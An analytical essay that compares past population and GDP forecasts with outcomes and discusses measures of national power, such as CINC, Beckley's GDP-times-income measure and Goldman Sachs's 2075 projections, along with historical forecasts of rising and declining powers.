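### Two old revisions

The UN's 1968 revision shows that checking a projection against a single year can mislead. It projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, about half a per cent more than the actual 4.44 billion given by Our World in Data. But its projected growth was too slow until 1975 and too fast afterwards, and its total happened to overtake the real one in 1980. For 2000, it was the worst of the UN's forecasts. By Keilman's figures, its projected yearly growth for India between 1965 and 1980 was too high by 0.35 to 0.45 percentage points, which adds 5 to 7 per cent to the population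 over 15 years.

The table compares more recent projections, from the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects* (2015), with the UN's 2024 figures.

| | 2015 revision | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| World population in 2024 | about 8.0 billion | 8.2 billion |
| China | roughly constant until the 2030s, then a slight fall | peaked before 2024 |
| India | passes China by 2022 | passed China in 2023 |
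| Nigeria | passes the United States by about 2050 | fertility falling slightly faster than expected |

The 8.0 billion comes from a straight line between the 2015 revision's figures for 2015 and 2030. The true path curves slightly above that line, so the projection was about 1 or 2 per cent too low. It fell short even though China had far fewer births than projected, partly because the UN has since raised its estimate of the 2015 population.

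The Chinese row matters most for great-power comparisons. The 2015 revision projected the date when India would overtake China to within a year or so, but it put the start of China's population decline about a decade too late. The resulting error in China's projected population is much larger for 2075 than for 2024, because the projection also counts the future descendants of children who were never born.

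### The UN's figure for 2100

The UN has revised its projection of world population in 2100 both up and down. Big Picture Agriculture (2016), a blog, quotes the economist Adair Turner as saying that the UN's figure rose from around 9 billion in 2008 to around 11 billion. The central projection has since changed as follows.

| Revision | Largest population by 2100, in billions | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
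| 2012 | 10.9 | 2100, still growing |
| 2015 | 11.2 | 2100, still growing |
| 2017 | 11.2 | 2100, still growing |
| 2019 | 10.9 | 2100, still growing |
| 2022 | 10.4 | 2086 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 2084 |

The figures for 2019 to 2024 come from Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), and the 2017 figure comes from Population Matters (2017), a campaign group. The United Nations now expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, about 700 million fewer than it expected a decade earlier. It attributes the change mainly to lower fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China, and partly to slightly faster fertility declines in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. Fertility fell more slowly than expected in Pakistan, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

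The UN put the chance of a population peak this century at 23 per cent in its 2015 revision and 27 per cent in its 2017 revision. It now puts the chance at 80 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came after 2017.

The UN's 2024 revision changed the projected total, lowering earlier projections for Asia, Africa and Latin America and raising them for Europe and Northern America. Of the large powers, China, Russia, Japan and Germany have already passed their peak populations. India and the United States are still growing, though the UN expects that the American population would peak much sooner without immigration.

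The UN's next revision of its population projections is late. The UN published new figures in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024, and The Overpopulation Project expected the next set on 11 July 2026. Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, a presentation for the campaign group Population Connection, expects the release in the middle of 2027. In October 2026 the UN Population Division's website still presented the 2024 revision as the current one and gave no date for the next and no reason for the delay, so the explanation that aid cuts contributed comes only from campaigners. There was also a three-year gap between the 2019 and 2022 revisions. For now, the most used projections in the world rest on estimates that stop at 2023.

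### Whether the revisions show bias

If forecasters use all the information they have, their next revision should be about as likely to go up as down. A run of revisions in one direction suggests that they are adjusting too slowly. The UN has lowered its central projection three times in a row. Three revisions would all go the same way by chance one time in four, so the run by itself is weak evidence. The UN had earlier raised its projection from 9 to 11 billion, which counts against the idea that it always projects too many people.

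In 2015 the UN projected a population of 11.2 billion in 2100, with a 95 per cent interval of 9.5 to 13.3 billion. By 2024 the central figure had dropped by a billion, more than halfway to the bottom of that interval, with 76 years still to go. If uncertainty about 2100 shrank at an even pace, a typical change over nine years would be about 0.3 billion. Early changes are probably larger than that, because new information about fertility affects the projected size of several generations. Starting from 2015 also exaggerates the fall, because that year's projection was the highest in the series, but the fall from the 2012 revision is still 0.7 billion. A fall of this size suggests that the interval was too narrow, the central path was too high, or both.

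The evidence of bias is strongest for births in low-fertility countries. The National Research Council found that past projections of the TFR in industrial countries were too high by 1.5 per cent on average after 5 years and by up to 4.5 per cent after 20. Ciganda and colleagues found the same tendency in the UN's current model, and Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick report that recent births have again fallen short of projections. The UN has responded by lowering the long-run fertility levels it assumes in steps, each time after births had fallen below its projections.

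The known bias in projections of births doesn't show that the most pessimistic population forecasts are right. If Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick are right about a peak of 9 billion, the UN's forecast of about 10 billion for 2056 will be about 11 per cent too high after some 30 years. That would be a larger error than in any of the forecasts for 2000 that the UN has made since 1958, the worst of which was 7 per cent too high after 32 years. An error that large is possible, since fertility is now falling in nearly all countries at once and errors for different countries will offset each other less. But on the record alone, a population smaller than the UN expects is more likely than one that peaks as low as 9 billion.

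### The fifty-year test

Almost no population projections have been tested over fifty years. The UN's first projections, published in 1951, went only to 1980. The longest projection in the National Research Council's review covered 42 years, from 1958 to 2000. It came close partly because its errors in births and deaths offset each other.

Pearl and Reed's curve is one of the few forecasts that can be checked at exactly fifty years. It was within 2 per cent after thirty years and 17 per cent too low after fifty. One curve for one country proves little, but it shows that a forecast can be accurate for decades and later go wrong.

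Otherwise, we can only extrapolate. The average country's error grew by about 2.5 percentage points for every extra five years. At that pace, the error would reach about 27 per cent after fifty years. Over 20 years, errors for countries with more than 100 million people were about a third of the average. If the same were true over fifty years, their error would be about 9 per cent. A forecast that was 9 per cent too high for one great power and 9 per cent too low for another would put the ratio between their populations off by about 20 per cent. In the projections by Benzell and colleagues that use the UN's newer figures, China's economy in 2075 is only 17 per cent larger than America's, so a population error of that size could change which is larger.

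Even this may be too optimistic, because errors in births and deaths offset each other less over longer horizons. Unlike errors in old-age survival, errors in births carry over into the next generation. The two errors can balance for a generation, as they did in the UN's 1958 forecast, but after that the error in births keeps growing.

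## How national power is measured and economic size is projected

A 9 per cent error in a population forecast could change which great power is projected to have the larger economy in 2075. Whether the state with the larger economy is also the stronger one depends on how power is defined.

Political scientists define power in two ways. For Robert Dahl, one state has power over another if it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. This is the power most people care about, but it shows only in outcomes, so nobody can measure it in advance. Hans Morgenthau instead listed nine things that strong states possess, including geography, industrial capacity, population and the quality of diplomacy. Williams's online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* notes that Morgenthau's approach gives researchers things they can count, and that most scholars of conflict now use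 it. Forecasters have little choice but to do the same, because they can project a state's workforce to 2075 but not its influence. In what follows, national power means the resources a state can use to affect what other states do.

### Six shares of the world

The most common measure in research on war is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from an academic project called the Correlates of War. It is the average of a state's shares of six world totals:

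```
CINC = ( share of world population
       + share of urban population
       + share of iron and steel production
       + share of energy consumption
       + share of military personnel
       + share of military spending ) / 6
```

Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* scores national power from 1816 to 2022. A state with all the world's people, steel, energy use and armed forces would score 1. The United States had the highest actual score in 1945, according to the *cow_nmc* manual for peacesciencer, a software package for conflict researchers.

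An old typing error shows how much one wrong number can change a country's score. One version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million, which raised its score from 0.05 to 0.11. Each item counts for a sixth of the score, so the 0.06 rise means the error increased Russia's share of the world's soldiers by about 36 percentage points.

Half of the index counts people, as inhabitants, city residents or soldiers, and steel and energy are its only measures of technology. China now makes more than half the world's steel, which alone adds about 0.09 to its score. The equal weights are a convention, and nobody has shown that a tenth of the world's steel adds as much to national power as a tenth of its military spending.

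### Britain and China in the Opium Wars

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, thinks that totals of this kind mislead because they ignore what a large population costs. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that power depends on net resources, meaning what a state has left after paying to feed its people, run its economy and keep order at home. Since no country publishes such a figure, he uses a stand-in:

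net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

GDP measures the size of the economy, and GDP per person is a rough guide to how efficiently the country uses it.

Beckley's test case is the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, in which Britain defeated China. China's economy and military budget were more than twice the size of Britain's, and it had 800,000 soldiers, while Britain sent about 7,000. China's GDP stayed above Britain's throughout, but Britain was far ahead by his measure.

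The two rankings differ because GDP times GDP per person equals GDP squared divided by population. China had about 400 million people and Britain about 27 million, a ratio of 15 to 1. If China's economy was 2.5 times Britain's, the average Briton produced six times as much as the average Chinese person, and Britain's score was 6 ÷ 2.5 = 2.4 times China's. The result is sensitive to the GDP estimates, which are rough for China in the 1840s. If China's economy was nearly four times Britain's, the scores would be equal.

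CINC combines different kinds of national strength in one score. China, with a third of the world's people, would get about 0.06 from population alone, while Britain would get about 0.08 from making about half the world's iron. The index therefore treats China's people, most of them poor farmers, as contributing two thirds as much to national power as the industry that built Britain's steam gunboats. Beckley calls CINC's comparison of the two countries nonsensical.

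His own measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, also produces strange results. In 2024 Switzerland had an economy of about $0.9 trillion and an income of about $104,000 per person, while Russia had about $2.2 trillion and $15,000. At market exchange rates, Switzerland scores about three times as high as Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads. The measure corrects for the cost of supporting a poor population, but it also gives high scores to small, rich countries that could never field a large army. It works best for comparing large states.

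For the United States and China, the choice of measure matters more than almost any other decision a forecaster makes. Beckley's measure multiplies the size of an economy by its income per person. At market rates, the American economy is about 1.5 times China's, and China has four times as many people, so the American score is more than nine times China's. At PPP, China's economy is a third larger, but the American score is still more than twice China's. In Goldman Sachs's figures for 2075, the United States has only the third-largest economy, but its score is still twice China's and four times India's.

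Scholars comparing the United States and China therefore disagree about how many great powers there are. Lind (2024) argues in *Back to Bipolarity* that China's rise has returned the world to two. Beckley argues in *Unrivaled* that the United States will remain the only superpower. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* groups him with Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who also think that GDP overstates China's strength.

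Other measures are meant to show how well a state uses its resources. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a book from the research organisation RAND, separates a country's resources, such as technology, skilled people and capital, from its performance, which includes the state's capacity to control and organise society. Performance probably explains much of China's defeat, but nobody has a method for projecting it over fifty years, so long-range forecasts of power rest mostly on GDP.

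### Output from workers, capital and technology

Most long-run GDP projections start from the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which output depends on the number of workers (L), the stock of capital such as machines and buildings (K), and total factor productivity or TFP (A), the part of output that workers and capital don't explain:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is capital's share of income, usually about a third. For small yearly changes, the equation becomes a sum of growth rates:

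growth of output = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Goldman Sachs's economists argue on VoxEU that a projection to 2075 can focus on these three inputs because recessions and booms mostly cancel out over decades. *The Path to 2075* (Daly and Gedminas, 2022) explains how the bank's model projects each input for 104 countries.

To project the number of workers, they start with the UN's projections of the population over 15 and partly adjust for the share of the population that is of working age. Over the past 20 years, when that share fell by one percentage point, the employed share of the population fell by only about 0.25 points, because people retired later. The bank's earlier model assumed that the workforce shrank in step with the working-age population.

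For capital, they need a starting stock, which few countries measure well. They estimate it from yearly investment (I), the growth rate of capital (g) and the share of capital that wears out each year (δ):

starting capital = I ÷ (g + δ)

If a country with a GDP of $10 trillion invests $2.4 trillion a year, and its capital stock grows by 3 per cent a year while 5 per cent wears out, the starting stock is 2.4 ÷ (0.03 + 0.05) = $30 trillion. Each year the model subtracts wear and adds new investment, so the next year's stock is 30 − 1.5 + 2.4 = $30.9 trillion. Investment falls as a share of GDP when the country has more children and old people per worker.

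TFP is the hardest part. The model treats the United States as the technological frontier, and poorer countries grow faster because they can copy what already works there. In the data for 2000–2020, a country with half of American income per person grew about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than the richest countries, and one near the American level had no such advantage. A simple rule that fits this is

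extra growth = speed × (1 − income relative to the United States)

with a speed of 0.05. But this was an unusually good period for poor countries. In the 1980s and 1990s they didn't catch up on average, so Daly and Gedminas fit their rule to forty years of data and get a slower speed than in their earlier projections. Under the simple rule, a country that starts at a quarter of American income would be here after fifty years:

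| Speed | Income relative to the United States |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 48% |
| 0.01 | 35% |

All three speeds are plausible for some group of countries in some period, and they more than double the projected income between them.

Some countries catch up faster than their income alone would suggest, and the model has to allow for that. Goldman Sachs used to score each country on its institutions, education, openness to trade and similar conditions. The scores explained past growth fairly well but predicted future growth poorly, so Daly and Gedminas dropped them. They now give each country a bonus or penalty based on its recent productivity growth. This adjustment halves every five years, so a starting bonus of one percentage point makes a country's economy about 7 per cent larger over the whole period. China and India started with the largest bonuses among the big economies, and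 Brazil and South Africa with the largest penalties.

Suppose that in the $10 trillion economy the workforce shrinks by 0.3 per cent a year, capital grows by 3 per cent and TFP by 2 per cent. Output then grows by 2 + 3 ÷ 3 − 0.3 × 2 ÷ 3 = 2.8 per cent. The model repeats this for every country and year to 2075. It gives these average growth rates, in per cent a year:

| | 2024–29 | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s | 2060s | 2070s |
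|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| China | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| India | 5.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The growth rates are calculated, but the population path, the speed of catching up, the pace at which the bonuses fade and steady progress at the American frontier are all assumed. Daly and Gedminas attribute most of China's slowdown to demography and think the UN's population projections are more likely to be too high than too low.

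### The exchange rate decides the ranking

To compare economies in dollars, Daly and Gedminas also project exchange rates. Prices are lower in poor countries and tend to rise towards rich-country levels as incomes grow (the Balassa–Samuelson effect). A poor country's currency therefore gains value after adjusting for inflation. They also assume that currencies far from their usual level for a country's income gradually move back. Both effects lead them to project that the yuan will rise against the dollar.

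This assumption has a surprisingly large effect. Applying only the growth rates above to the model's GDP figures for 2030 gives these results, in trillions of 2021 dollars:

| | 2030 | 2075, growth alone | 2075, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.0 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| China | 24.5 | 46.0 | 57.0 |
| India | 6.6 | 28.7 | 52.5 |

On growth alone, China would draw about level with the United States in the 2040s and then fall behind. Its first place in 2075 depends on the yuan gaining about 24 per cent in real terms after 2030, and India's second place depends on the rupee gaining more than 80 per cent. Currencies normally rise as economies catch up, so the assumption is reasonable, but Daly and Gedminas note that this method forecast the dollar badly in the decade before they wrote.

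The date at which China passes the United States follows from a simple formula:

years until overtaking = ln(US GDP ÷ China's GDP) ÷ China's yearly gain

China's annual gain on America is the difference between their growth rates plus the real rise of the yuan. The number of years China needs to overtake is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of America's GDP to China's, divided by that gain. The IMF's market-rate figures for 2026 are $31.8 trillion for America and $20.6 trillion for China, which give a logarithm of 0.434. If China gains 3 per cent a year, it overtakes in about 14 years, around 2040. At 2 per cent it overtakes around 2048, and at 1 per cent around 2069. Daly and Gedminas projected a date around 2035, but they did so when China's economy was a little under 80 per cent of America's, and it is now about 65 per cent. If the gain falls to zero before the gap closes, China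 never overtakes, as Capital Economics expects.

China's economy is already larger than that of the United States at purchasing power parity (PPP). For military strength, the right figure lies somewhere between the PPP and market-exchange-rate figures. China pays its soldiers and shipyard workers Chinese wages, so a yuan of military spending buys more there than the market exchange rate suggests. But China pays world prices for oil and imported equipment.

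### What a percentage point does in fifty years

Small differences in growth rates produce large differences in output over fifty years because growth compounds. At 4 per cent a year, output after fifty years is 7.1 times its starting level (1.04^50), and at 3 per cent it is 4.4 times. An error of one percentage point a year therefore changes the final figure by a factor of about 1.6.

Goldman Sachs projects that China's economy will be 11 per cent larger than America's in 2075. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in yearly growth would produce that gap over fifty years. No economist can forecast growth over half a century that precisely, so the projections can't show which of the two will be ahead. They do support the claim that both will be far larger than the fourth-placed economy, Indonesia, which is projected to reach $14 trillion.

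### How wide the range should be

Goldman Sachs gives no range of error, but economists have estimated one from the historical record. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used income per person in 113 countries, with 97 per cent of the world's people, from 1900 to 2017. Their model splits each country's income into two parts:

log income of a country = common trend + the country's own gap from it

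The common trend follows average income in the rich countries, and its growth rate can drift up or down for decades. Each country's gap from that trend moves very slowly towards a shared average. The half-life, which measures how long a country's position persists, is about 230 years for the typical country and about 410 for the United States. Older growth studies found that countries close about 2 per cent of the gap each year, which gives a half-life of about 35 years.

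The shared average is also only a little over half of the rich countries' income. China was already near it in 2017, so the model projects that China will grow no faster than the common trend from now on. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, projects that China's income per person will rise from about a sixth of America's to about two fifths. Müller and colleagues estimate from the data how fast the gaps close, without modelling why a particular country is poor. That makes their model less reliable for a country whose policies have changed sharply, as China's did after 1978.

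The model gives a two-in-three chance that income per person in the United States will grow by between 0.6 and 2.7 per cent a year over the next fifty years. At the bottom of that range the average American would be 1.35 times as rich as today, and at the top 3.8 times. The two-in-three range is wider for most countries, averaging 2.7 percentage points, and the 90 per cent interval is typically about 5 points wide.

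A simpler method shows where the width comes from. If every year's growth were an independent draw around a fixed average, the range for average growth over h years, estimated from T years of data, would be

average growth ± σ × √(1/h + 1/T)

where σ is the typical yearly deviation. With σ at 4 per cent, fifty years ahead and a century of data, that is about 0.7 points either side. The range in the model is wider because growth has good and bad decades that don't cancel quickly. How much the common growth rate drifts is a matter of judgement, since 118 years of data hardly constrain it. When Müller and colleagues assumed half as much drift, the two-in-three range for common growth over a century narrowed from 0.9–2.7 per cent to 1.3–2.6, and with half as much drift again as in the main version it widened to 0.5–2.9.

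Rankings depend on the ratio between countries. The common trend cancels out of that ratio, leaving only each country's gap from the trend. In the model, that gap typically changes over fifty years by 0.68 on a logarithmic scale for China and 0.39 for the United States. If the two changes are independent, the ratio of the countries' incomes per person typically changes by about 0.78 on the same scale, or a factor of 2.2 up or down. The 11 per cent lead that Goldman Sachs projects for China in 2075 is much smaller than that.

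Müller and colleagues tested the model by fitting it only on data up to 1977. That version was too optimistic, with 57 per cent of countries ending up in the lowest quarter of its predictions after 20 years and 46 per cent after 40. Versions fitted on data up to 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well over the next 20 to 30 years.

Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ran a longer test of simpler models, using data for 23 mostly rich countries going back to the late nineteenth century. Their forecasts started from dates between 1918 and 1939 and gave ranges meant to contain the outcome 68 per cent of the time. For growth in income per person, the ranges from several models came close to that rate in the median country, but results varied widely between countries. In their 2024 revision, which covers ten economic variables, they found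 some models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years but none at 50. Even the wide ranges may therefore be wrong, and the evidence doesn't show by how much.

### From population to power

Population affects a state's power mainly through its workforce, the cost of supporting its old people, the supply of military recruits and immigration. Economists disagree about the size of each effect.

If capital's share of income is a third, a country that loses 10 per cent of its workers produces about 7 per cent less at first, and 10 per cent less once its capital stock has shrunk to match. Economists disagree about how many workers an ageing country loses. Suppose the working-age share of its population falls from 65 to 55 per cent. If employment falls in step, the country loses about 15 per cent of its workers relative to its population. Under the 0.25 rule, the employed share falls by only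 2.5 points, say from 50 to 47.5 per cent, which is a loss of 5 per cent. But Daly and Gedminas note that much of the recent rise in retirement ages came from fewer people retiring early, and a country can make that change only once. Economists also disagree about whether firms short of workers automate faster, and whether older workforces come up with fewer new ideas.

An ageing country spends more on pensions and health care. If a pension is 45 per cent of the average wage and there are three workers per pensioner, pensions take 15 per cent of wages. With 1.5 workers per pensioner, they take 30 per cent. Wages are about 60 per cent of GDP, so the extra cost is about 9 per cent of GDP, more than twice the share the United States spends on its armed forces. Emerging economies are ageing too, and their median age rose from 19 to 30 in the past fifty years (Goldman Sachs, 2025). How much this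 reduces military power depends on politics as much as economics, because a government can cut pensions or raise the retirement age. An authoritarian government may find that easier, and families in China already bear much of the cost of supporting old people.

Ageing also reduces saving and investment, but the loss may be small where a country already invests too much. Capital Economics expects China's population to fall by 10 per cent by 2050, and thinks China's model of investing up to half of its GDP is reaching its limits anyway.

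Population affects military power most directly through the number of recruits. South Korea had 254,300 births in 2025, about 130,000 of them boys. If every one of them serves 18 months, the army will have about 195,000 conscripts at a time in the mid-2040s, while the armed forces today number about 450,000. A much larger country such as China is far from this limit. If China has 8 million births a year, about 4 million of them boys, and its 2 million soldiers serve four years on average, it needs to recruit about one young man in eight. Military planners disagree about how far drones and other machines can replace soldiers. CINC counts every soldier equally, so a country that replaces soldiers with drones scores lower on military personnel.

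Immigration can offset all of these losses, and it is the only part of demography that a government can change within a few years. On Beckley's measure, which is GDP squared divided by population, extra people raise a country's power as long as each adds more than half the average output per person. If immigration raises the American population by 10 per cent and each newcomer produces 70 per cent of the average, GDP rises by 7 per cent and the score by 4 per cent (1.07² ÷ 1.10). If the population instead grew by 5 per cent because retired people lived longer, the score would fall by about 5 per cent. Economists disagree about how much immigrants add beyond their own work. Some immigrants start companies or invent things that raise everyone's productivity, while others cost public budgets more than they pay in tax, and the balance depends heavily on their age and skills.

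## How past forecasts of rising and declining powers fared

Growth models give very wide ranges for fifty years ahead, but the forecasts people remember usually gave one answer, such as the year in which a rival would pass the United States. These famous cases can show how such forecasts go wrong, but not how often, because they are not a random sample. People remember the forecast that Japan would overtake America because it failed so visibly, and Goldman Sachs still refers to its 2003 projections because China did rise. Hardly anyone collects old forecasts that expected little to change.

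These forecasts can also be compared with the naive prediction that the United States will always have the largest economy. That prediction has been right every year for more than a century at market exchange rates, but wrong since about 2016 at PPP.

### The Soviet Union in Samuelson's textbook

In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, one of the most widely used in America, Paul Samuelson put Soviet output at about half of American output and growing faster. He expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States between 1984 and 1997 (Marginal Revolution, *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, 2010). Later editions repeated the analysis with later dates, and by 1980 the range was 2002 to 2012.

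The forecasts extrapolated growth rates. An economy half the size of its rival catches up in 36 years if it gains 1.9 per cent a year on that rival, and in 23 years if it gains 3 per cent. At those speeds, Soviet output would have risen from 50 per cent of America's in 1961 to between 72 and 88 per cent by 1980. But Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks between 1960 and 1980 kept the ratio constant while maintaining that the Soviet economy was growing faster. Those claims contradict each other, as anyone comparing two editions could have noticed.

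Angus Maddison, an economic historian, later estimated Soviet output at 35 per cent of America's in 1950, 43 per cent in 1973 and 34 per cent in 1990, the year before the Soviet Union broke up. The 1989 edition of Samuelson's book still took the Soviet economy as proof that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive". Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage on Econlib, adds that competing textbooks were also too optimistic.

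Brad DeLong has defended the textbook writers, though Caplan disputes his argument in another Econlib post. DeLong starts from the production function that Goldman Sachs uses today. Soviet productivity was lower than American productivity, but economists had no strong reason to expect the gap to widen. If the gap stayed the same, heavy Soviet investment would make output grow faster than in America. The productivity assumption failed because, by most Western estimates, Soviet productivity growth had fallen to almost zero by the 1970s. Levy and Peart blame the textbooks for assuming that the Soviet economy was efficient and for ignoring its institutions.

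### Herman Kahn's Japan

Herman Kahn, an American futurist, argued in *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970) that Japan's output would match America's by about 2000. He pointed to high saving, a well-educated workforce and national determination to catch up.

Simple extrapolation gives the same date. In 1970 Japan's economy was 19 per cent the size of America's at market exchange rates. It had grown by 10.4 per cent a year in the 1960s, and the American economy by about 4.5 per cent. At those rates, Japan would have drawn level around 2000. Because Japan had only half as many people, the average Japanese person would have had to produce about twice as much as the average American.

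Japan's growth fell to 5 per cent a year in the 1970s, 4 per cent in the 1980s and 1.8 per cent in the 1990s. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) dates the end of Japan's fastest period to 1970, the year Kahn's book came out.

Kahn's forecast for Japan seemed close to right for a while at market exchange rates. In 1995, when the yen was very strong, Japan's economy was 73 per cent the size of America's by that measure, but only about 38 per cent at purchasing power parity. By 2025 the market-rate figure had fallen to 14 per cent.

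### Paul Kennedy and American decline

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy compared the leading states since 1500 and argued that they decline when their military commitments outgrow their economic base, which he called imperial overstretch. He thought the United States was at risk of this and that its share of world output and power would keep shrinking.

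Kennedy gave no date or figure, so his forecast is hard to score, and the result depends on which rival the United States is compared with. Between 1985 and 2025, the American economy went from 14 times the size of China's to 1.6 times, but from three times the size of Japan's to seven times. The American share of world output at market rates was a little over a quarter both when Kennedy wrote and in 2025.

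Kennedy correctly expected China to rise. He was partly right about the Soviet Union, describing its economic problems at length but not expecting it to collapse. He did not foresee that the Soviet collapse would relieve the strain on America. American military spending fell from about 6 per cent of GDP in the mid-1980s to a little over 3 per cent today, so the overstretch he warned about shrank while the country's lead over most rivals grew.

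### Why fast growth rarely lasts

Samuelson and Kahn both treated a country's recent growth as a lasting feature. Pritchett and Summers tested this assumption by comparing each country's growth in income per person in one decade with its growth in a later one, using data on up to 142 countries since 1950.

| Time between the two decades | Correlation of growth rates |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 to 0.36 |
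| One decade | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Two decades | −0.02 to 0.15 |

Countries' economic growth in one decade explains only 6 to 13 per cent of the variation in their growth in the next. With a gap of two decades, it explains almost none, which is a serious problem for fifty-year forecasts.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Extreme results usually owe something to temporary luck or circumstances, so the next result tends to be nearer the average. A simple forecasting rule based on it is

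```
expected growth = average + 0.3 × (current growth − average)
```

Countries grow by about 2 per cent a year on average. For a country growing by 9 per cent a year, the rule gives 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.1 per cent a year over the next decade.

Pritchett and Summers also found 28 episodes since 1950 in which income per person grew by more than 6 per cent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth in the period that followed was 2.1 per cent. Only two episodes, in South Korea and China, were followed by even faster growth. The median length partly reflects the method, which excluded episodes shorter than eight years, but the fall in growth doesn't depend on that. Brazil grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years.

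Extrapolation works well for countries that already grow at an average pace. Projecting Denmark's 1890–1916 growth forward from its 1910 income would have forecast its income per person in 2010 to within about 1 per cent. Such successes may make economists too confident about extrapolating growth elsewhere.

Pritchett and Summers used their regressions, which also allow for poorer countries catching up, to forecast growth in China and India from 2013. Ten years of results are now available, and the table gives annual growth in income per person, in per cent.

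| | 2000–2010 | Their forecast, 2013–2023 | Official figures, 2013–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9.7 | 5.0 | about 5.7 |
| India | 6.0 | 4.2 | about 5 |

Both countries slowed but still grew faster than forecast. A forecast of 7 per cent growth, the cautious option in the debate at the time, would have been further off for both. The usual forecasters did better over shorter periods. In 2013 the IMF forecast that China would grow 6.5 per cent a year in 2014–2018, which was almost exactly right. Pritchett and Summers also thought China's authoritarian government made a sudden stop in growth more likely, but China's growth has fallen gradually so far.

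The blog post *Regression to the Mean* (2014) objects that the same argument would have applied to China in 1990, 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010. This is a strong objection. China's income per person grew by 7.6 per cent a year from 1977 to 1991, so in 1991 the simple rule would have predicted growth of 3.7 per cent a year. Growth from 1991 to 2010 was actually 8.6 per cent a year, which left Chinese incomes about 2.4 times as high as the rule implied. Regression to the mean is the best starting assumption for a country chosen at random, but it would have missed the most important economic change of the period.

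### Goldman Sachs and the BRICs

The best-known forecast of China's rise came from Goldman Sachs, which grouped Brazil, Russia, India and China as the BRICs. *Dreaming With BRICs* (Wilson and Purushothaman, 2003) used an earlier version of the bank's current growth model to project the four economies and six rich ones to 2050. Wilson and Purushothaman rejected simple extrapolation, which would have made China's economy 25 times the size of America's by then.

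They gave their figures in 2003 dollars. The US price index in DBnomics' *Implicit price deflator for final sales to domestic purchasers* rose 61 per cent from 2003 to 2024, and another year of inflation brings the rise to about 65 per cent. Adjusted for that inflation, the projections for 2025 compare with actual GDP as follows, in trillions of dollars.

| | Projected in 2003 | Actual, 2025 | Error |
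|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.9 | 19.6 | −14% |
| India | 5.2 | 3.9 | +34% |
| Russia | 3.7 | 2.6 | +45% |
| Brazil | 2.8 | 2.3 | +21% |
| The four together | 28.6 | 28.4 | +1% |
| United States | 30.3 | 30.8 | −2% |
| Japan | 9.2 | 4.4 | +107% |
| Germany | 4.3 | 5.0 | −15% |
| United Kingdom | 4.1 | 4.0 | +1% |
| France | 3.5 | 3.4 | +3% |
| Italy | 2.7 | 2.6 | +5% |

This is a good forecast by the standards of the field. Wilson and Purushothaman expected the BRICs to be over half the size of the six rich economies by 2025, and the actual figure was 57 per cent. If the ten economies had kept their 2003 shares of the total, China's economy would now be only about $4.4 trillion. Wilson and Purushothaman also correctly projected that China would pass Germany by 2007, but it passed Japan in 2010, about five years earlier than they expected.

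Large errors cancelled out in the totals. Wilson and Purushothaman projected that China's output would grow by 5.8 per cent a year, which would multiply it by 3.5, and that the yuan would more than double in real value. By official figures, output grew by about 8 per cent a year, which multiplied it by about five, while the yuan gained only around 40 per cent. China also raised its estimate of its 2004 GDP by 17 per cent after a census of businesses, so the projection's starting figure was too low.

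India grew slightly faster than projected, but its economy is a quarter smaller in dollars than Wilson and Purushothaman expected. They projected that the rupee would gain nearly 80 per cent in real value by 2025, but it gained almost nothing. Goldman Sachs's more recent projection that India will have the second-largest economy in 2075 depends on a similar gain. Most of the error for Japan came from the yen. Wilson and Purushothaman assumed that rich countries' exchange rates would stay roughly stable, but the yen lost nearly half its real value against the dollar. Japan's output also grew by only about 10 per cent, against a projected 28 per cent.

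Wilson and Purushothaman had warned that their projections for Russia and Brazil depended on sound policy. *A lac a month for all* (2003), an article in the Indian magazine Business World, objected that the model left out the quality of national policies. Wilson and Purushothaman's own test on 1960–2000 pointed to the same weakness. Even with the actual population figures for those years, their method would have been too optimistic about India, Brazil and Argentina and too pessimistic about the fast-growing Asian economies.

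Goldman Sachs made its BRICs forecast worse by updating it. All four economies soon beat the projections, as Goldman Sachs (2005) reported, and by 2010 Brazil's economy was 2.8 times the projected size. The bank then brought forward the date when it expected the four together to pass the United States. The 2003 projections put this in 2027, *Is this the 'BRICs Decade'?* (Wilson, Kelston and Ahmed, 2010) put it by 2018, and a year later the bank expected it in 2015, according to The Moscow Times (2012). The four economies together were about 8 per cent smaller than the United States in both 2015 and 2025.

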